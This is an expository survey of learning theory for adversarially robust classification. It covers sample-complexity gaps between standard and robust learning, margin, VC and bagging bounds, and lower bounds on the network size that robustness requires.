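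With d = 3072 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate agrees with its class 60% of the time. A learner with one training example (x, y) can use the halfspace w = yx. Its score on a new example has a mean of 4τ²d = 123 and a standard deviation of about 54, so the standard classification error is about 1%. But all 3072 weights have absolute value 1, so an ℓ∞ adversary with r = 0.1 can lower the score by 307, which raises the error above 99.9%.

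More examples help, as in the Gaussian model. Schmidt and colleagues prove that any algorithm that outputs a halfspace needs at least about r²d examples, up to logarithmic factors, to get its robust error clearly below 1/2. This is more than the Gaussian model's r²√d at the same r, but halfspaces in the Bernoulli model can only withstand small perturbations. Even the ideal weights w = θ give a mean score of only 2τd, and the adversary can lower the score by rd, so these weights fail on most inputs once r exceeds 2τ. No halfspace has a small robust error beyond r = 3τ. At radii of about this size, roughly d^(−1/4), the requirement r²d is again about √d.

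Rounding the input before applying the halfspace removes the need for more examples. Each coordinate becomes +1 if it is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. An adversary with r below 1 cannot change the sign of any coordinate, so rounding restores the original input exactly. With rounding, the halfspace learned from one example has a robust error equal to its standard error, about 1%. It also withstands perturbations up to r = 1, compared with at most 3τ = 0.3 for a plain halfspace.

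The Bernoulli model requires extra examples only if the classifier must be a halfspace. When a linear classifier needs far more data to become robust, the data may be hard to learn robustly, as in the Gaussian model, or the restriction to linear classifiers may be the cause. We can't distinguish these cases from the standard sample complexity, because it is one example in both models.

Rounding works because the designer knows that clean inputs lie on the corners of a cube. It would not help in the Gaussian model, where clean inputs can lie anywhere in the space.

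### What unlabelled examples can replace

The lower bound for the Gaussian model is on the number of labelled examples. But the learner mostly needs a more precise estimate of the direction of θ, and unlabelled inputs also carry information about that direction. In 2019, several groups independently showed that unlabelled inputs can replace most of the labelled examples.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, use the shape of the unlabelled data. The two clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin, so the combined cloud is longest along the line through θ and −θ. A learner can find this line without labels by choosing the direction in which the inputs spread out most. One labelled example is then enough to tell which end of the line belongs to +1. When d is large enough, one labelled example and a number of unlabelled examples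 proportional to d give a halfspace with a robust error of at most 1% for r up to 1/2.

Carmon and colleagues need fewer unlabelled inputs because they use self-training. The learner first builds a rough halfspace from its labelled examples and uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled inputs. It then multiplies each of those inputs by its guessed label and averages the results. If the rough halfspace is wrong a third of the time, a third of the inputs enter the average with the wrong sign. They cancel another third and leave a signal of about θ/3. The noise shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so the direction of the average still approaches that of θ. The smaller signal doesn't matter because a halfspace through the origin depends only on the direction of w.

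For σ² = √d and a large enough d, Carmon and colleagues prove that one label and 288r²√d unlabelled inputs reduce the average robust error to 0.1%. When every input is labelled, their bound is 4r²√d examples. Self-training thus replaces nearly all the labels but uses up to 72 times as many inputs. The number of inputs still grows with √d. The lower bound also still applies to the total number of inputs, because an unlabelled input cannot be more informative than the same input with its label.

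The unlabelled inputs also have to come from the right distribution. If only a fraction α of them belong to the two classes and the rest are pure noise, self-training needs 1/α² times as many inputs in total, or a hundred times as many when one input in ten is relevant.

A more general inequality explains why labels matter so little for robustness. If an adversary can make a classifier err on an input, then either the classifier was already wrong there or its prediction changes somewhere within the perturbation ball. Robust error is therefore at most the standard error plus the probability that the prediction changes within the ball. Checking for such a change takes no label, so Zhai and colleagues split the learning problem into a stability part and an accuracy part, and only the accuracy part needs labels.

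*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) restates the Gaussian gap and the result that order √d unlabelled examples close it, and uses this to motivate a new form of adversarial training. According to the paper, comparisons between training methods usually forbid extra data, so researchers use altered copies of the labelled images instead. This weakens the link to the theorem, which assumes fresh, independent inputs. In the Gaussian model, a copy of a training input would have the same noise as the original, so averaging copies would not remove it.

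### Other norms and other noise

The rate r²√d applies to round noise and an ℓ∞ adversary. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, allow noise of any covariance and perturbations in any norm. Write Q(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds t. The robust error of a halfspace with weights w and b = 0 is exactly

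Q( (w·θ − r‖w‖∗) / s )

where s is the standard deviation of the noise in its score.

The adversary's best strategy is to move the two class centres towards each other. If the noise is the same in every direction and the adversary is ℓ∞-bounded, this shrinks every entry of θ towards zero by r and sets entries with absolute value below r to zero. The best robust classifier is the ordinary best classifier for the shrunken centres, and its robust error is Q(S/2), where S is the distance between those centres in units of the noise.

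The distance left after an attack depends on how the signal is spread over the coordinates. Dan and colleagues compare two cases that are equally easy without an adversary, both with σ = 1, ‖θ‖₂ = 6 and an ℓ∞ radius of 6/√d. If the signal is spread evenly over all coordinates, the adversary cancels it completely, and no classifier has a robust error below 1/2. If the signal is all in one coordinate, the adversary barely reduces it, and the best robust error in high dimensions is about one in a billion.

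Dan and colleagues also show that, with m examples, the best learner's robust error exceeds the smallest possible by an amount of order e^(−S²/8) × d/m, up to lower-order terms in S. The same formula holds for standard learning, with the original distance in place of S. An adversary therefore slows learning about as much as moving the class centres closer together would. The formula applies to training sets large enough to give good estimates of θ and the noise, so it does not replace the √d result, which concerns a learner with only a few examples.

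The √d gap also appears with the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2 adversary with radius r√d lowers the score by r√d × ‖w‖₂. Since ‖w‖₂ is also mostly noise when m is small, the same calculation gives about r²√d examples. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves a related result for an ℓ2 adversary of this scale. In its setting, a transformer learns each new task from labelled examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. To come within the same fixed distance of the best possible error, the transformer needs one example for standard prediction and order √d for robust prediction. Adversarial training on many earlier tasks does not remove the gap, even though all the tasks share the same means and covariance up to a rotation.

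### The overlap between the classes

The classes overlap in both models, so one can object that these results don't concern linearly separable data. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so an input labelled +1 occasionally lands deep among the inputs labelled −1, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian model is never strictly separable. In the Bernoulli model, every corner of the cube can occur with either label.

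However, the overlap is extremely small. The best halfspace has w = θ and a standard error of Q(√d/σ). With d = 3072 and σ = 4.8, this is Q(11.5), or about 4 × 10⁻³¹. When every entry of θ is +1 or −1, its robust error at r = 1/2 is Q(5.8), or about 4 × 10⁻⁹. In a training set of 50,000 examples, the chance that any example lies on the wrong side of this hyperplane or within 1/2 of it is about 1 in 5,000. Almost every training set of this size drawn from the model is therefore linearly r-separable at r = 1/2.

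A version with no overlap would have to start from a distribution on which some halfspace has zero robust error, then show that few examples still suffice for accuracy and that no learner becomes robust from equally few. This is not automatic, because a learner who knows that no input lies within r of the right hyperplane can reject every halfspace whose boundary passes within r of a training point.

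In the Gaussian model, knowing that the data are linearly r-separable barely helps the learner. Suppose we discard every input that the halfspace w = θ does not classify robustly. The remaining data are exactly linearly r-separable. Trimming the data this way can help a learner only if the original model would have produced a discarded input among the m training examples or the test example. The probability of this is at most m + 1 times the probability of discarding a single input, which shrinks exponentially in √d, while the number of examples in the lower bound grows only like √d/log d. In high dimensions, the lower bound therefore holds almost unchanged for the trimmed data, and one example is still enough to learn an accurate halfspace. About r²√d examples are also still enough to learn a robust one, so trimming cannot widen the gap between the two sample sizes either.

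## Data needed when a robust linear classifier exists

On the trimmed Gaussian data, a learner needs about r²√d examples to find a robust halfspace, but only one to find an accurate halfspace. Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that on linearly r-separable data in general, this difference can grow in proportion to d. They also find that a learner can do without many of the extra examples when the classes are farther apart than the adversary's radius requires.

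### What a large margin saves

When the margin is large, the maximum-margin halfspace has a better guarantee than the general bound of (d + 1)/(m + 1) on its expected standard error. Define the aspect ratio of a distribution as

ρ = (largest ℓ2 distance between two inputs) / (largest ℓ2 margin of any halfspace)

A classical result of Vladimir Vapnik shows that the expected standard error of the maximum-margin halfspace is at most of order ρ²/m, regardless of the dimension. For example, if no two inputs are more than 10 apart and the margin is 1, then ρ² = 100, and a number of examples proportional to 100/ε is enough for an expected error of ε.

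Robust error can depend on the dimension d even when standard error does not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues state that for any radius r, any ρ above 20, every learning algorithm and every m, there is a linearly r-separable distribution with an aspect ratio of at most ρ on which the algorithm's expected robust error is at least of order d/m. On the same distribution, the maximum-margin halfspace has a standard error of order ρ²/m. The theorem covers adversaries in every ℓp norm with p > 1, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞, although ρ is always defined with ℓ2 distances.

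The ratio between the two rates is d/ρ², so the gap is clear only when d is well above ρ². With ρ above 20, ρ² is above 400, so the ratio is below 2 for 784-pixel images and below 8 for CIFAR-10, where d = 3072. Because both rates omit constants, a ratio below 2 means little.

### Why the robust halfspace is hard to find

The hard distributions are only just linearly r-separable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues build them from d parallel line segments in d-dimensional space. Segment i starts far out on the i-th coordinate axis and runs in the direction (1, ..., 1). In the version for an ℓ∞ adversary, every coordinate rises by 4.5r from one end of a segment to the other. Inputs near the start are labelled −1, those near the end are labelled +1, and a stretch of length 2r between them is empty. The adversary can push inputs from both sides up to the centre of the empty stretch, so a robust hyperplane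 has to cross every segment at that centre. These d centres determine the hyperplane.

An accurate hyperplane can cross each empty stretch anywhere. All the centres lie close to the middle of their segments, so a learner that has found the segments' common direction can label every input correctly. A robust learner has to locate each centre separately, which it can do only from examples near the edge of the empty stretch. Each segment receives about m/d examples, so the one closest to the edge is typically about d/m of the segment's length away. The learner makes its robust mistakes on new inputs that fall between that example and the edge.

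The published proof covers less than the theorem states, because it considers only learners that output a halfspace and only large training sets. A smaller example avoids both restrictions, at least for an ℓ∞ adversary and m ≥ d. Write eᵢ for the input with a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. For each i, a fair coin decides once and for all which of two inputs the distribution contains:

- eᵢ + (r, ..., r), with the label +1
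- eᵢ − (r, ..., r), with the label −1

These inputs are easy to classify accurately because their coordinates sum to 1 + rd when the label is positive and 1 − rd when it is negative. With d = 784 and r = 0.1, the maximum-margin halfspace trained on just one example of each label has zero standard error.

A robust halfspace also exists for every outcome of the coins. One such halfspace has b = −2 and gives coordinate i the weight 3 if its input is labeled positive and 1 if it is labeled negative. The score y(w·x + b) of every input is then 1 plus r times the sum of the weights. An ℓ∞ adversary can lower the score by at most r times that sum, so the score stays at least 1.

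To find such a halfspace, the learner has to know how each coin landed. The point eᵢ lies within r of both possible inputs, so a robust classifier must give it the label of the one in the distribution. A learner that has not seen that input can only guess the label, no matter what kind of classifier it outputs. Suppose all but one of the d inputs have probability 1/m each. A training set of m examples then misses about 37% of these inputs, and the learner guesses wrongly on about half of the missed ones. Its expected robust error is about 0.18d/m, or 1.8% after 7,840 examples.

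Montasser and colleagues call points like the eᵢ robustly shattered. They prove that if a family of classifiers robustly shatters k points, every learner needs at least on the order of k/ε examples to reach a robust error of ε. The aspect ratio ρ in the example is about 2.1, so the gap does not require ρ to be above 20.

In this example, the extra data is needed only for the last 2% of the radius. The halfspace trained on two examples fails on all 782 other inputs at r = 0.1, but it withstands every perturbation of up to 0.098.

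### The adversarial perceptron

If a hyperplane can separate the classes with room to spare after perturbations of size r, a simple algorithm can use that extra room. The robust margin γᵣ is the largest ℓ2 distance that a hyperplane can keep from every input's perturbation ball while separating the balls by class. The robust aspect ratio ρᵣ is the ℓ2 diameter of the union of these balls divided by γᵣ. Both quantities use ℓ2 distances whatever the adversary's norm, because any hyperplane that separates the balls by class is robust.

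The algorithm of Bhattacharjee and colleagues combines adversarial training with the perceptron, a learning rule from the 1950s that changes its weights only when it makes a mistake:

1. Start with w = 0.
2. Take the next training example (x, y).
3. Find the z within distance r of x that has the lowest score y(w·z).
4. If that score is zero or negative, add yz to w. Otherwise leave w unchanged.
5. After one pass through the training set, return the halfspace sign(w·x).

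A short argument limits the number of updates. Suppose a hyperplane through the origin, with a unit vector u as its weights, keeps a distance of at least γᵣ from every perturbed input, and no perturbed input has an ℓ2 norm above B. Each update raises u·w by at least γᵣ. It also raises the squared length of w by at most B², because w gave the added point a score of zero or less. After t updates, u·w is therefore at least tγᵣ, while the length of w is at most B√t. Since u has length 1, u·w cannot exceed the length of w, so

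t ≤ B²/γᵣ²

however many examples the algorithm sees.

To turn this into a bound on robust error, Bhattacharjee and colleagues stop the algorithm after a random number of examples between 0 and m. The classifier has not seen the next example, so its chance of a robust mistake on it equals the expected number of updates in a run of m + 1 examples, divided by m + 1. This is at most B²/(γᵣ²(m + 1)). For hyperplanes that do not pass through the origin, they shift the data and add a constant coordinate that the adversary cannot change, which increases the bound by only a constant factor. The expected robust error is then of order ρᵣ²/m. At r = 0, the same argument gives the dimension-free rate ρ²/m for standard error.

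For an ℓ2 adversary, the ball around each input reduces the margin by r and adds 2r to the diameter. If the diameter is 10 and the margin is 1, the ratio grows as follows:

| r | ρᵣ | ρᵣ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 484 |
| 0.9 | 118 | 13,924 |
| 0.99 | 1,198 | about 1.4 million |

When ρᵣ² exceeds d, the worst-case rate d/m is the better guarantee. Ignoring constants, in 784 dimensions the perceptron's bound improves on d/m at r = 0.5 but not at r = 0.9. For the hard distributions used in the lower bound, γᵣ is zero, so the perceptron's bound is infinite.

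The bound also implies that giving up any fixed fraction of the radius removes the dimension from the rate. If data is linearly r-separable in the ℓ2 norm, its margin is at least r, so at a radius of (1 − η)r, the robust aspect ratio is at most (ρ + 2)/η. The square of (ρ + 2)/η can still be large, reaching 48,400 when ρ = 20 and η = 0.1.

### An ℓ∞ adversary can bring the dimension back

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the perceptron's bound as independent of the dimension. For an ℓ2 adversary it is. But an ℓ∞ ball of radius r is a cube, and its opposite corners are 2r√d apart in the ℓ2 norm. The enlarged data is at least that wide, so

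ρᵣ² ≥ 4r²d/γᵣ²

The dimension cancels only if γᵣ grows like r√d. Whether it does depends on how the signal is spread over the coordinates. Suppose the data consists of the two inputs y(2r, ..., 2r), one for each label y = ±1. The robust margin γᵣ is r√d and the enlarged data has a diameter of 6r√d, so ρᵣ² is 36 in every dimension.

If the whole signal is instead in one coordinate, the inputs are y(2r, 0, ..., 0). The robust margin is only r, because the other coordinates add nothing to it, but the cubes are as wide as before. Then ρᵣ² = 4(d + 8), or 3,168 for d = 784, and the bound is worse than the worst-case rate.

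An ℓ∞ adversary can remove the guarantee of dimension-free learning, but a large bound does not prove that the task needs many examples. On these last two inputs, the algorithm needs only one update if it leaves the first example unperturbed. It may do so because every perturbation has the same score when w = 0.

### The worst case over all distributions

Cullina and colleagues show that the sets of robust mistakes that halfspaces can make have VC dimension d + 1, the same as without an adversary. This seems to contradict the d/m lower bound. In their proof, they scale each halfspace so that the dual norm of w is 1. The signed distance from an input to the hyperplane is then y(w·x + b), which is linear in w and b. For m fixed inputs, the possible lists of m signed distances therefore lie in a linear space of at most d + 1 dimensions.

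A halfspace makes a robust mistake on an input exactly when its signed distance is at most r. If m is larger than d + 1, there are numbers v₁, ..., vₘ, not all zero, such that the sum of vᵢ × distanceᵢ is zero for every halfspace. Flip all their signs if necessary, so that v₁ + ... + vₘ is at least 0. Subtracting r from every distance then gives

sum of vᵢ × (distanceᵢ − r) = −r × (v₁ + ... + vₘ) ≤ 0

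No halfspace can have a distance above r wherever vᵢ is positive and at most r wherever vᵢ is negative, because the sum would then be positive. At least one pattern of robust mistakes is therefore impossible, so halfspaces cannot produce all patterns on more than d + 1 inputs. The adversary does not raise this limit, because it only subtracts the same number from every distance.

*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) bounds the robust generalization gap. With order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, the robust error on the training set is within ε of the robust error on new inputs for all halfspaces at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. According to *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020), robust learning of halfspaces takes essentially as many examples as standard learning, even when no halfspace is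 perfect.

These results are about the worst distribution for each task. On the worst distribution for standard learning, the margin can be tiny, and learning an accurate halfspace then also takes order d/ε examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the result of Cullina and colleagues does not guarantee a distribution that has a large margin and is still hard to learn robustly. Lower bounds for Gaussian data do not provide one either, because the bound by Dan, Wei and Ravikumar falls to order d/m² when the two clouds are so far apart that a sample of m inputs looks linearly r-separable.

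An adversary can make learning harder for other families of classifiers than for linear ones. A proper learner must output a classifier from the family it is trying to match, while an improper learner may output any classifier. For every m, Montasser and colleagues built a family of VC dimension 1 on which any proper learner with m examples has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The distinction between proper and improper learners hardly matters for standard error, where a proper learner that minimizes training errors needs close to the optimal number of examples.

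For a family of VC dimension V, an improper learner from 2019 needed V × V*/ε examples, up to logarithms, where V* is the dual VC dimension. The dual swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in the family that can together produce every combination of labels as the input varies. For halfspaces V* is about equal to V, but for some families it is 2^(V+1) − 1. Until 2026, it was therefore possible that robust learning required exponentially more data than ordinary learning in the worst case.

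### Voting among robust classifiers

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved that order (V + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for a robust error of ε when the family contains a perfectly robust classifier. The result holds for every perturbation map, meaning any rule that lists the allowed perturbations of each input, not just for balls in some norm. Ordinary learning has the same rate, and it is the special case in which the map allows no change, so no learner can improve on this rate for all perturbation maps.

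Both papers use bagging, which trains many classifiers on random parts of the training set and outputs their majority vote. In both, each classifier is a robust empirical risk minimizer. Montasser draws the examples for each part with replacement, while Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each example with probability 1/2.

A majority vote can be robust even when none of its classifiers is. A minimizer may misclassify some point in almost every perturbation ball, and an adversary attacking it alone will find that point. To defeat the vote, the adversary needs a single point that at least half the minimizers misclassify. In the family of VC dimension 1 on which proper learners with m examples fail, no two classifiers err at the same point inside the balls.

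Hanneke and Shaeiri start their proof with m examples on which some classifier in the family makes no robust mistake. They train a minimizer h(A) on every subset A of the examples and let all 2^m minimizers vote. They then leave out each example in turn and check whether the vote trained on the others makes a robust mistake on it. Let q be the number of examples for which it does, and for each of these, let zᵢ be one perturbation on which the vote is wrong. The claim to prove is that q is at most 60V.

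1. If the vote without example i is wrong at zᵢ, at least half of the minimizers trained without example i are wrong there. Half of all subsets omit example i, so at least a quarter of all 2^m minimizers are wrong at zᵢ.
2. An average minimizer is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the q chosen perturbations. This is possible only if at least 1/16 of the minimizers are wrong on q/5 or more of them.
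3. For q ≥ V, a family of VC dimension V can produce at most (eq/V)^V different patterns of mistakes on q fixed points, where e is about 2.718. At least 2^m/16 minimizers have q/5 or more mistakes, so at least 2^m/(16(eq/V)^V) of them must share one such pattern.
4. A minimizer that is wrong at zᵢ cannot have trained on example i, since training on it would have made the minimizer correct on the whole perturbation set. All the subsets behind the shared pattern therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do that.

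Comparing the last two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/V)^V

The left side grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows only as a power of q. The left side is already larger at q = 60V, so q must be less than 60V.

So if we hide one of m random examples, the vote trained on the rest makes a robust mistake on it with probability at most 60V/m. As in the maximum-margin argument, the same bound applies to the expected robust error. Hanneke and Shaeiri combine the votes from training sets of increasing size to get a guarantee that holds with high probability.

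The adversary has almost no effect on the count, because once the proof has fixed one perturbation per example, it deals with ordinary mistakes on q points. The ordinary VC dimension is therefore enough. Robust training matters only in step 4.

Robust and ordinary learning have the same rates, but these simple proofs give them different constants. For halfspaces in 784 dimensions, the bound 60V/m falls to 1% at 4.7 million examples, while the maximum-margin bound on standard error needs about 78,500. Halfspaces do not need a vote, because Cullina and colleagues showed that a single robust minimizer is enough. On linearly r-separable data, the maximum-margin halfspace in the adversary's norm is such a minimizer.

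For other families, the vote can require training many minimizers. Using all subsets of just 50 examples would require about 10¹⁵. Montasser shows that order V* + log(1/δ) random samples are enough, and that in general a learner cannot succeed with far fewer. For any V and any number of training examples, some families have V* = 2^(V+1) − 1 and contain a perfectly robust classifier, yet any learner that calls the minimizer at most V* − 1 times has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. At V = 10, even 2,046 calls can be too few, whereas in ordinary learning a majority vote of three minimizers achieves the optimal rate.

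The lower bound relies on limiting the information available to the learner. For any V* − 1 classifiers from such a family, there are two points with different correct labels to which each classifier gives the same label. Neither more training examples nor a better way of combining the classifiers helps the learner tell the two points apart on a new input.

Both papers assume exact robust minimizers, which adversarial training only approximates. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would narrow their robust generalization gap.

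### How the results fit together

For halfspaces, the rates up to constants and logarithms are:

| What the learner can count on | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear r-separability only | d/m | d/m |
| Also a small aspect ratio ρ | the smaller of d/m and ρ²/m | d/m |
| Also a small robust aspect ratio ρᵣ | the smaller of d/m and ρ²/m | the smaller of d/m and ρᵣ²/m |

The distribution-free theorems describe the first row, where robustness requires no extra data. The lower bound of Bhattacharjee and colleagues describes the second. With a large margin, standard learning needs far fewer examples than in its worst case. The robust learner loses this advantage because the adversary uses up the margin, but the bound does not raise its data requirement above the worst case for standard learning. Only the part of the margin beyond r can reduce the number of examples the robust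 learner needs, as in the third row.

Montasser and colleagues describe a measure of capacity that helps explain the loss. The fat-shattering dimension, a standard tool for margin bounds, is the largest number of inputs that halfspaces can label in every combination when each label must hold on the whole ℓ2 ball around its input. It stays small when the balls are large relative to the spread of the data. This limit does not apply to robustly shattered points such as the eᵢ, because the two labels belong to two different inputs on either side of eᵢ, and neither input ever has to take both. The number of things to learn can therefore grow with d even when the balls are large.

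The 2026 theorems compare the learner with the best robust classifier in the chosen family. If that classifier has robust error R, they guarantee the learner an error close to R, but R can be large. For the row of five alternating points, the best guarantee for a learner compared with halfspaces is a robust error of 40%, even with unlimited examples. A richer family can reduce R to zero, but the number of examples needed then depends on the family's VC dimension, which may have to be enormous for the family to contain even one robust classifier.

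## When every robust classifier must be very large

Nakkiran described two tasks, one mild and one extreme, on which only a more complex classifier can be robust. Li and colleagues then built linearly separable data on which the size of every robust neural network must grow exponentially with the dimension.

### A faint coordinate and a hard function

Nakkiran's extreme example is the earlier one in which a single faint coordinate carries the label. For a string z of n random bits and a function g with values 0 and 1, the input and its label are

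x = (r·g(z), z) and y = g(z)

so the labels here are 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. The halfspace that answers 1 when the first coordinate exceeds r/2 has a standard error of 0. An ℓ∞ adversary with radius r can set that coordinate to r/2 in every input, which erases it. For r below 1/2, the adversary cannot change what the other coordinates round to. A classifier that rounds them to recover z and then computes g(z) therefore has a robust error of 0.

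Every robust classifier must compute g. Suppose a classifier f has a robust error of 10%. An adversary could change the original input for a string z into r/2 followed by z, so f must label this new input correctly for at least 90% of all strings. Running f on the new input therefore gives g(z) for those strings.

Nakkiran chooses a g that is hard on average, meaning that any program whose running time is below some exponential in n is wrong on almost half of all strings. A randomly chosen g works. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions on n bits but only 2^L programs of L bits, so most functions have no description much shorter than a full table of their values. At n = 100, the table has about 10³⁰ entries. Nakkiran concedes that a task this hard is "unlikely to appear in Nature", but g only has to be too hard for the classifiers under consideration, such as neural networks of a given size.

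### A gap that rounding closes

The milder example is the Bernoulli model with a known θ. Every coordinate agrees with the label with probability 0.51, and the adversary has an ℓ∞ radius of 1/2. Since θ is known, a learner has nothing to estimate, so any failure of halfspaces comes from the limits of halfspaces as a class.

With 13,600 coordinates, the halfspace that sums them all misclassifies about 1% of unperturbed examples. Random noise of up to 1/2 in each coordinate raises the error only to about 1.3%, but the adversary raises it to nearly 100%. As before, rounding the coordinates first undoes the attack.

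No halfspace does well here. For halfspaces whose weights are all 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

where γ depends only on the radius and is about 0.16 at r = 1/2. A standard error of 1% then forces a robust error of at least 52%. A halfspace that uses a single coordinate withstands every perturbation below 1, but both its errors are 49%. Nakkiran draws a wider conclusion from this. Researchers had observed that more robust classifiers tend to be less accurate, and some argued that the tasks themselves impose this trade-off. In this example the trade-off exists only among halfspaces, and the rounding classifier escapes it.

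A neural network can avoid this problem by imitating rounding, which takes only a few units per coordinate. No such shortcut exists in the example with the hard function.

### Linearly separable data that defeats every small network

Li and colleagues measure size by the number of parameters in a ReLU network, a neural network whose units output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Write D for the class distance. Their main theorem covers the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and any small fixed D. It gives a size N of order

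(1/D)^((d−1)/6)

such that, for every radius r below D/2, there are two linearly separable sets in the unit cube that are at least D apart and have the following property. On every μ-balanced distribution over the two sets, every ReLU network with at most N parameters has a robust error of at least Cμ. The constant C does not depend on the dimension, and the proof allows C = 0.1.

The theorem asserts that there is a single pair of sets that no network with up to N parameters can classify robustly, however it is trained. This is stronger than the claim that each small network fails on some pair, since that pair could differ between networks. But the theorem only asserts that such a pair exists, and other pairs with the same distance between classes can be easy to classify robustly.

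A distribution on M points is μ-balanced if each point has a probability of at least μ/M. The uniform distribution has μ = 1, so small networks have a robust error of at least 10%. If half of all draws land on one point and the rest are uniform, μ is about 1/2 and the lower bound drops to about 5%. Some such condition is necessary because, if almost all draws land on two points with different labels, a halfspace can classify those two robustly and have a low robust error even if it misclassifies the rest.

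Li and colleagues also prove that if the classes only have to be D apart, a network may need exponentially many parameters just to be accurate. On linearly separable data, an accurate classifier needs only d + 1 parameters, so any need for exponential size there comes from robustness. For an upper bound, they show that a network with about (D/2 − r)^(−d) parameters is always enough for zero robust error. The worst-case size required for robustness is thus exponential in d, though the upper and lower bounds are far apart.

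### Why small networks fail

The construction extends the row of five alternating points to more dimensions. It places a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, with K values per axis, where K is 1/D rounded down. The grid has M = K^(d−1) positions, which I will call cells.

 Give every cell a label φ, either +1 or −1, in any way at all, and store the label in the last coordinate:

x = (cell, 1/2 + s·φ(cell)), with 0 < s ≤ r

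The hyperplane at height 1/2 in the last coordinate separates the classes. Two points with different labels lie in different cells, so they differ by at least 1/K in some coordinate, and 1/K is at least D. All 2^M labellings therefore meet the conditions of the theorem. (For the ℓ2 norm, Li and colleagues replace the grid with a large set of points in a ball that are all at least D apart.)

The adversary can move every point to height 1/2, so a network that is robustly correct on a point must give the flattened point (cell, 1/2) the label φ(cell). Nothing in the flattened point indicates its label, so the network itself has to store the labels.

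Suppose that for every labelling, some network with at most W parameters has a robust error of at most 10% on the uniform distribution. These networks can have different shapes, but they all fit inside one network with about W layers of W units each, and so about W³ parameters. With the right weights, this architecture can match any labelling on at least 90% of the flattened cells.

If the family of classifiers matched every labelling on all M cells, its VC dimension would be at least M by definition. The 10% error rate complicates this, because the wrong cells can differ from one labelling to the next. Li and colleagues get around the problem by counting labelled subsets that contain half the cells.

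With M = 10, for example, there are 1,024 labellings, and for each one some network labels at least nine cells correctly. Nine cells contain 126 subsets of five, so there are at least 1,024 × 126 correctly labelled subsets, counting repeats. Each labelled subset can occur under at most 32 labellings, because only the other five cells can vary, so at least 4,032 of them are distinct. There are 252 ways to choose five cells out of ten, so for at least one choice the networks produce 16 or more of the 32 possible labellings of those five cells.

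For general M, the same counting argument gives a set of M/2 cells on which the enveloping network produces at least 1.6^(M/2) labellings. A family of VC dimension V can produce at most (eq/V)^V labellings on q points, a bound also used in the proof for bagging. With q = M/2, this bound is less than 1.6^(M/2) whenever V is at most q/10, so V must exceed M/20.

The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most roughly the square of its number of parameters. For the enveloping network, this bound is about W⁶, so W must be at least of order M^(1/6), which is K^((d−1)/6).

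Only this last step depends on the type of network. Li and colleagues therefore extend the result, with a different exponent, to every family whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in its number of parameters. This includes networks with sigmoid units. The extension does not cover the one-parameter rule based on sin(θx), because its VC dimension is infinite.

### How large is very large?

At a class distance of 0.2, the lower bound in d dimensions is 5^((d−1)/6), ignoring constants. In 10 dimensions this is about 11, no more than the number of parameters in a halfspace, so the bound is trivial. It passes a billion at d = 79, and for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, it is about 10⁹¹.

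The exponent 1/6 comes largely from the method of proof, because the enveloping network cubes the number of parameters and the VC bound then squares the result. Counting the possible architectures separately avoids the cubing. There are at most about W^(2W) ways to connect a network with W parameters, which is negligible compared with the number of patterns that each architecture can produce. The exponent then improves to 1/2, up to logarithms, and the bound in 10 dimensions rises from 11 to around 1,400.

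A bound in bits is stronger still and does not use the VC dimension. If a network has a robust error of at most 10%, its outputs on the flattened grid differ from φ in at most M/10 cells. Any one set of outputs is that close to at most 2^(0.47M) labellings. Covering all 2^M labellings therefore takes at least 2^(0.53M) different networks, so for some labelling the file that describes the network has at least 0.53M bits. With d = 10 and D = 0.2, there are 5⁹ = 1,953,125 cells, and the file has at least about 130 kilobytes, equivalent to about 32,000 parameters of 32 bits each, while an accurate halfspace for the same data has 11 parameters.

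### What the same data costs to learn

Li and colleagues do not state a bound on training examples, but one follows from their construction. Choose the label of each cell by a fair coin, and draw m training examples and one test point uniformly from the M cells. The test point lands in a cell that the training set has missed with probability (1 − 1/M)^m. The training set then contains no information about that cell's label, and the adversary erases the copy in the last coordinate. Whatever label the learner's classifier gives the flattened point is wrong half the time, so for every learner

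expected robust error ≥ ½ (1 − 1/M)^m

With M = 5⁹ and m = 100,000, this is about 0.475. The maximum-margin halfspace trained on the same examples has an expected standard error of at most 11/100,001, or about 0.01%.

The bound is exact for a learner that knows the grid, memorizes the label of each cell it has seen and guesses the rest. Even this learner needs about 1.6 × M examples, or about 3.1 million here, to reduce its robust error to 10%. Since the bound is an average over labellings, every learner does at least this badly on some labelling.

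In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) prove a theorem of this kind with two values per axis instead of K. They show that for a training set of any size m, every learner has an average robust accuracy below 51% in log₂ m + 7 dimensions, rounded up. For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, 23 dimensions are enough. Their data has the same form as Nakkiran's example with a random g. A task of this form can therefore require a lot of computing time, many parameters and many training examples, all because the table is large.

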